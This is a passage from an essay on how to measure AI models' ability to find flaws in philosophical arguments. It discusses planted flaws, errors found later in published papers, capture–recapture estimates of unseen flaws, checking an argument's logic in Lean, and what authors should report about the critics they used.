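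Strohmaier anticipates the reply that a wide search needs a way to discard bad results. He expects the most progress in areas where software can verify at least part of the work, such as decision theory, formal theories of knowledge and metaphysics based on axioms. Elsewhere, he thinks AI could examine thousands of combinations of positions and work out which can be held consistently after reflection.

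Strohmaier's answer is convincing for the formal areas but less so for the rest. He writes that there are always more counterexamples to consider and that spending more on computing will bring better results. In the Counterexample Game, 50 rounds of searching produced mostly invalid counterexamples, because nothing outside the models checked them. If only one objection in ten is valid, a search that produces a thousand leaves a judge with 900 bad ones to reject. A system that looks for consistent combinations of published positions may also keep any mistaken assumption those positions share.

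Strohmaier acknowledges that there are no well-documented cases yet of AI solving a philosophical problem. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* doubts that foreseeable language models will produce sufficiently good and novel philosophy on their own, and recommends using them to organise the existing literature. Using them this way would still help an author find transferred objections and recognise restated ones. For instance, Clay and Ontiveros' system stores its interpretations of philosophers with their sources and rival readings, so a user could look up where an objection came from.

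A more direct test of novelty would check whether a model raises objections that philosophers published only after its training ended, since its training data could not have included them.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, have organised a competition to gauge AI's abilities in philosophy "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI, each with a report on how they produced it. Autonomous AI agents could also enter if a person supplied a real name and an email address. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

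The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other specialists in several areas of philosophy. They are better placed than the participants in Meng and colleagues' study to recognise a borrowed idea. The reports could also help readers separate the model's contribution from that of a person who suggested the main objection or picked the best of a hundred drafts.

A winning essay with a strong new objection would be evidence that a model, with some human guidance, can produce one, but not of how often models do so, because entrants choose what to submit. Entrants also pick their own topics, whereas someone testing an argument needs a critic that can find the flaw in that particular argument.

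## How to measure whether the test is hard

To judge how strongly a pass supports an argument, an author needs to know the critic's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the size of its blind spot. Measuring these requires arguments whose flaws are already known. Few philosophical arguments have been labelled in this way, so researchers have to plant flaws, wait for real ones to be discovered, or rely on indirect evidence, such as how much two critics' objections overlap.

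### Planted flaws

A researcher can put an error into a good argument and see whether the critic finds it. For example, Peter Singer's argument for famine relief has the premise that we ought to prevent something bad if we can without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The researcher could delete the condition about sacrifice, and the premise would then imply that you should give your life to cure a stranger's headache.

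The researcher runs the critic on a mixture of altered and unaltered arguments, and a judge rules on the objections. The share of altered arguments that fail estimates the detection rate, and the share of unaltered ones that fail estimates the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm estimate is unreliable in philosophy because the unaltered arguments may already have serious flaws. For example, many philosophers reject Singer's premise even with the condition. A safer measure is how much more often the critic raises the planted flaw against the altered copy than against the original, though this doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

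*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of correct and flawed reasoning in fields such as medicine, law, science and programming. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and specialists edited most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The medical errors were GPT-4's own mistakes. Models had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and identify any error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at recognising flawed solutions but much worse at identifying the errors in them.

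Some arguments in the programming data reach the right verdict on a program for bad reasons. Models did poorly on these, and a human expert's account of the error matched the recorded one only 26% of the time, compared with 60% for a wider set of arguments about programs. Critics who accept an argument's conclusion lack the clue that a wrong conclusion would give them, so planted-flaw tests in philosophy should include arguments for popular conclusions. Cooper and colleagues also suspect that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

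Those models date from early 2025 or before. Litvak ran a newer test for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71, and eleven systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing.

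Running a model several times on the same planted flaws also gives an estimate of its blind spot. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeat runs caught no additional errors. If that holds for GPT-5.5, the 29 errors it missed were in its blind spot. For arguments with one such flaw each, *b* would be 0.29, and the ceiling of 1/*b* on the likelihood ratio would be about 3.4. In Song, two fresh reviews found more errors than one did, so the result may depend on the model and the kind of error.

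*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms, which Litvak didn't, using 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. The critics reviewed a clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors, 357 in total, ranging from subtle to blatant. The prompt mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7, working as an agent that could run code, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked only for a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions and the same tools.

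Their false-positive rate is the share of a critic's objections to clean papers that are clearly false, which differs from the false-alarm rate used here. GPT-5.5 made 131 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 of them (9%) were false. With detailed instructions it made fewer false objections, 9 out of 69, but the rate rose to 13%. Neither rate measures how many sound papers would fail. If a judge upheld all 12 false objections, anywhere from one to 12 of the 15 papers could fail, a false-alarm rate of 7% to 80%.

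### Why planted flaws can be easier to find

The best comparison of planted and natural flaws comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review code for 42 circuits. Each circuit had a correct version, a version with a natural bug that a model had made while writing the code, and a version with a planted bug that changed a single operation. Together, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in the two comparisons (22% and 21%). The likelihood ratio of survival was therefore about 14 for natural bugs and 44 for planted ones. Testing the reviewers only on planted bugs would have overestimated the ratio for natural bugs about threefold.

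Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a natural one is in code that a model wrote to look right. A natural flaw in a finished argument has also already escaped its author, so it is more likely than a planted one to be in a blind spot that author and critic share. A famous argument like Singer's may be in the critic's training data, and the changed wording could then reveal the planted flaw, so unpublished arguments make a better test.

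Researchers can make planted flaws more realistic. In the method from *FLAWS* (2025), a model lists a paper's main claims, then creates an error that undermines one of them, changing several passages if needed to keep the text consistent. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) also used *sham edits*, which are harmless changes made to control for signs of tampering. The edits were hard to make well. In 8 of the 20 cases, the researchers had to replace an edit that didn't look natural, and two validators agreed on what an edit had damaged only 66% of the time.

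Sham flaws can also test the judge. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges matched reviewers' comments to a list of defects, some of which nobody had planted. A judge who credits a reviewer with finding a defect that isn't there is matching too loosely and would inflate the detection rate.

Planted flaws can be harder than natural ones if researchers select them for difficulty, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT's planted bugs. Wrong labels can also make a critic look worse than it is. Mahmud found six circuits whose "buggy" version worked properly and had failed its test only because of simulator quirks. Before he corrected the data, those six accounted for half the bugs the models had apparently missed.

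### Flaws that came to light later

Errors from published papers make a less artificial test than planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in one attempt. A system that divided each paper into sections and used more computation on the difficult sections found 90%.

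Gemini 3.1 Pro also took part in the other 2026 tests, with very different results.

| Test | Flaws | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, short prompt | Planted in astrophysics papers | 12% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, detailed prompt | Planted in astrophysics papers | 37% |
| Litvak | Planted in psychology papers | 42% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Natural, in mathematics and computer science papers | 55% |
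| Mahmud | Mostly natural, in hardware designs | 99% |

The last figure counts any rejection of a faulty design, while the others count only reports that identify the error. Even allowing for this difference, nobody could predict one of these rates from another, and none is a reliable estimate of how often the model would detect flaws in philosophical arguments.

A model may have learned about a published mistake during training. Researchers can rule this out by using errors that became public only after the model's training data ends. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) tried this with a famous 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole. In May 2026, Toda and a co-author published a counterexample to one of the paper's propositions. Later that month, Toda asked several models whether the proof was right. All of them initially endorsed the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro noticed some gaps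 but not the fatal one. When Toda asked about the faulty step, it agreed that the step didn't follow, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample different from the published one.

ChatGPT found the problem at the first request in two other papers, whose corrections dated from 2020 and 2023. It may have remembered the corrections, or those errors may have been easier to find. The models could have seen the correction in the Tirole test too, since a draft had been online since July 2025. But seeing it could only have helped them, so it can't explain why they missed the error. One paper is too few to estimate a detection rate, and newer models may do better.

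Developers often don't say when a model's training data ends. Of the four 2026 models that *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares, only one has a published cutoff date. Training a model from scratch on old texts doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that later material got into the training data despite extensive filtering, partly because library records can date every volume of a series by its first year. Later volumes of philosophy journals could be misdated in this way, including those of *Mind*, which has appeared since 1876.

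A larger problem is that philosophy has few agreed refutations. Ballantyne discusses two possible exceptions that David Lewis suggested: Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical systems and Edmund Gettier's 1963 attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. To illustrate Gettier's point, someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified, true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know the time. Every current model was trained on many discussions of this point. Even a model trained only on texts from before 1963 might have encountered it, because, as Ballantyne notes, Bertrand Russell had exposed the error decades earlier.

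Other philosophical refutations don't identify a particular false claim. In *Two types of refutation in philosophical argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes contrasts counterexamples like Gettier's with the refutations in Plato's dialogues, where Socrates typically shows that a person's claims conflict without showing which one is false. Researchers could lower the standard and use recent objections that the original author has conceded in print, but these would still be few, and would leave out good objections that an author refused to accept.

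False alarms are hard to measure with published work. A retraction notice usually describes one error, and *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) warns that the retracted paper may contain others, so an objection that doesn't match the notice may still be right. But many such objections are probably wrong. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors", and one model answered yes for over 90% of the articles in six of eight journals.

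### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

Comparing two critics' lists of flaws can provide an estimate of how many they both missed, even when nobody knows the total. Suppose one critic finds 12 valid flaws in a long argument, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second critic found 6 of the first critic's 12, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. Its 10 flaws would then be half of a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so both critics would have missed about 4.

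Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture* and use it to estimate the size of animal populations. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces its use for proofreaders to George Pólya in 1975. If the critics find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the formula is:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula assumes that the critics find flaws independently. Suppose the argument also contains 10 flaws that neither critic can see. The lists would be exactly the same, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 unseen. More generally, if the critics find shares *p* and *q* of the *N* flaws, the expected overlap is N × (pq + covariance), where the covariance measures how far the same flaws are easy for both. The estimate is then roughly:

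N × pq / (pq + covariance)

When the covariance is positive, the formula gives less than *N*. In the example, *p* is 12/30 and *q* is 10/30, so *pq* is 0.133. The actual overlap is 6/30, or 0.2, so the covariance is 0.067. The formula then gives 30 × 0.133/0.2 = 20.

Litvak's results show how badly independence can fail. If the best systems from the five companies in his test had missed errors independently, about 2 of the 100 errors would have escaped all five. At least 7 did, and capture–recapture would not have revealed those omissions.

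Mistakes by the judge can instead make the estimate too high. If each critic also makes three bad objections that the judge upholds, and none of these match, the estimate rises from 20 to 32.5 (15 × 13/6). If the judge fails to notice that two pairs of objections make the same point in different words, the overlap falls from 6 to 4 and the estimate rises from 20 to 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that ecologists have the same problem when they misidentify animals. Philosophical objections are easy to misidentify, since people can disagree about whether two of them make the same point.

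The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. One more shared flaw would lower it to 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four inspectors. The method gives no estimate for an argument that survives with no valid objections, because the formula becomes 0 × 0/0. It is more useful on an early draft, where a high estimate from a careful judge is a reason to keep looking, though a low estimate is little reassurance.

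### Checking the logic with Lean

Before a proof checker such as Lean can test an argument's logic, someone has to translate the premises and conclusion. The zombie argument takes one line in Lean:

`example (C P F : Prop) (h1 : C) (h2 : C → P) (h3 : P → ¬F) : ¬F := h3 (h2 h1)`

Here C means that zombies are conceivable, P that they are possible, and F that consciousness is physical. The premises are h1, h2 and h3, and the part after ":=" derives from them that consciousness is not physical. Lean accepts the proof, and would accept it even if zombies were inconceivable.

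The translation can also hide a flaw. Some philosophers distinguish what seems conceivable at first from what remains conceivable after ideal reflection. If the first premise is plausible only in the weaker sense and the second only in the stronger, the English argument uses "conceivable" in two senses. Lean accepts the proof if the translator writes C for both, but if the translator uses two symbols, it reports an error until a premise connecting them is added. Lean can't check which translation matches what the author meant.

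The translator may also repair the argument without saying so. To prevent this, *FormalTCS* (2026), a computer science paper, instructs its model to preserve and isolate questionable steps, and warns it that a statement can pass Lean's checks while misstating the original theorem. Translators should also check that the premises can all be true together, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

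Researchers can also use formal logic to label planted flaws reliably. Suppose a researcher takes the zombie argument that consciousness is not physical and deletes the premise that zombies are possible if they are conceivable. If zombies are conceivable but impossible and consciousness is physical, the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false. That case proves that the shortened argument is invalid, so a critic that finds no flaw in it has missed a real gap.

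### What people and other models add

Human critics can notice doubtful premises and mistranslations, but their accuracy needs measuring too, because a specialist's approval is not automatically strong evidence. In medical data that Recchia and colleagues had selected to be hard for GPT-4, individual doctors recognised 44% of the flawed answers and rejected 8% of the correct ones, so a correct answer was only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Lawyers judging single sentences in legal arguments rejected 82% of the flawed sentences and 4% of the correct ones, so a correct sentence was about 5 times as likely to pass.

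People also disagree about overall verdicts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Human reviewers add variety, since two of them rarely make the same points. They also add knowledge of a field's conventions, which the scientists in that study often found models lacked.

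That knowledge takes a long time to get. The scientists took nine and a half minutes on average to rate each criticism. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper, for about 30 cents. At the scientists' pace, a person would need about eight hours to check the comments on one paper.

Using models from other developers is a cheap way to find more errors. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, 20 more than the best one alone. Refine, the commercial tool, which cost about $50 a paper, found only 57, but it caught more of the errors the best model had missed than any other system did. An author should therefore choose the second critic that finds the most errors the first one misses, which may not be the one with the next-highest score.

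Each extra critic also brings more false alarms. If three critics each wrongly reject 20% of sound arguments, their errors are independent, and one upheld objection is enough to fail an argument, the panel rejects 49% of sound arguments. Judging the objections well can reduce this, but it takes work. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten problems per run, with a 10% chance each run that a critical error is among them. A person would have to read about a hundred reports from ten runs to find one critical error.

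### What to report

An author who says that an argument survived criticism should give readers enough information to estimate the likelihood ratio for themselves:

- The critic's name and version, the date, and any tools it could use. Litvak points out that developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.
- The exact prompt. Even the order in which it asks for things can matter. When Mahmud had GPT-4.1 trace the logic and give its reasons before its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.
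- The number of attempts, including those that found problems, and whether each began in a new conversation.
- Who judged the objections, with the objections and rulings attached. If a model was the judge, the author should test it on critiques that experts have already rated, such as Cooper and colleagues' dataset.
- The first and final versions of the argument, and how many attempts the final version faced.
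- The results on planted flaws, using the same critic, prompt and judge, with the number and kinds of flaws and the results on unaltered arguments.

Suppose an author tests the critic on 40 arguments with a planted flaw and 40 without one. The critic rejects 24 of the flawed arguments and 8 of the others, so an argument without a planted flaw is twice as likely to survive as one with a flaw, a likelihood ratio of 2. With so few arguments, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3, and a reader who began at 30% confidence should end between 36% and 56%. This range accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

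Strong claims need much larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a critic reaches the ratio of 21 needed to go from 30% to 90%, an author would have to see it catch 62 flawed arguments in a row, even if it never raised a false alarm.
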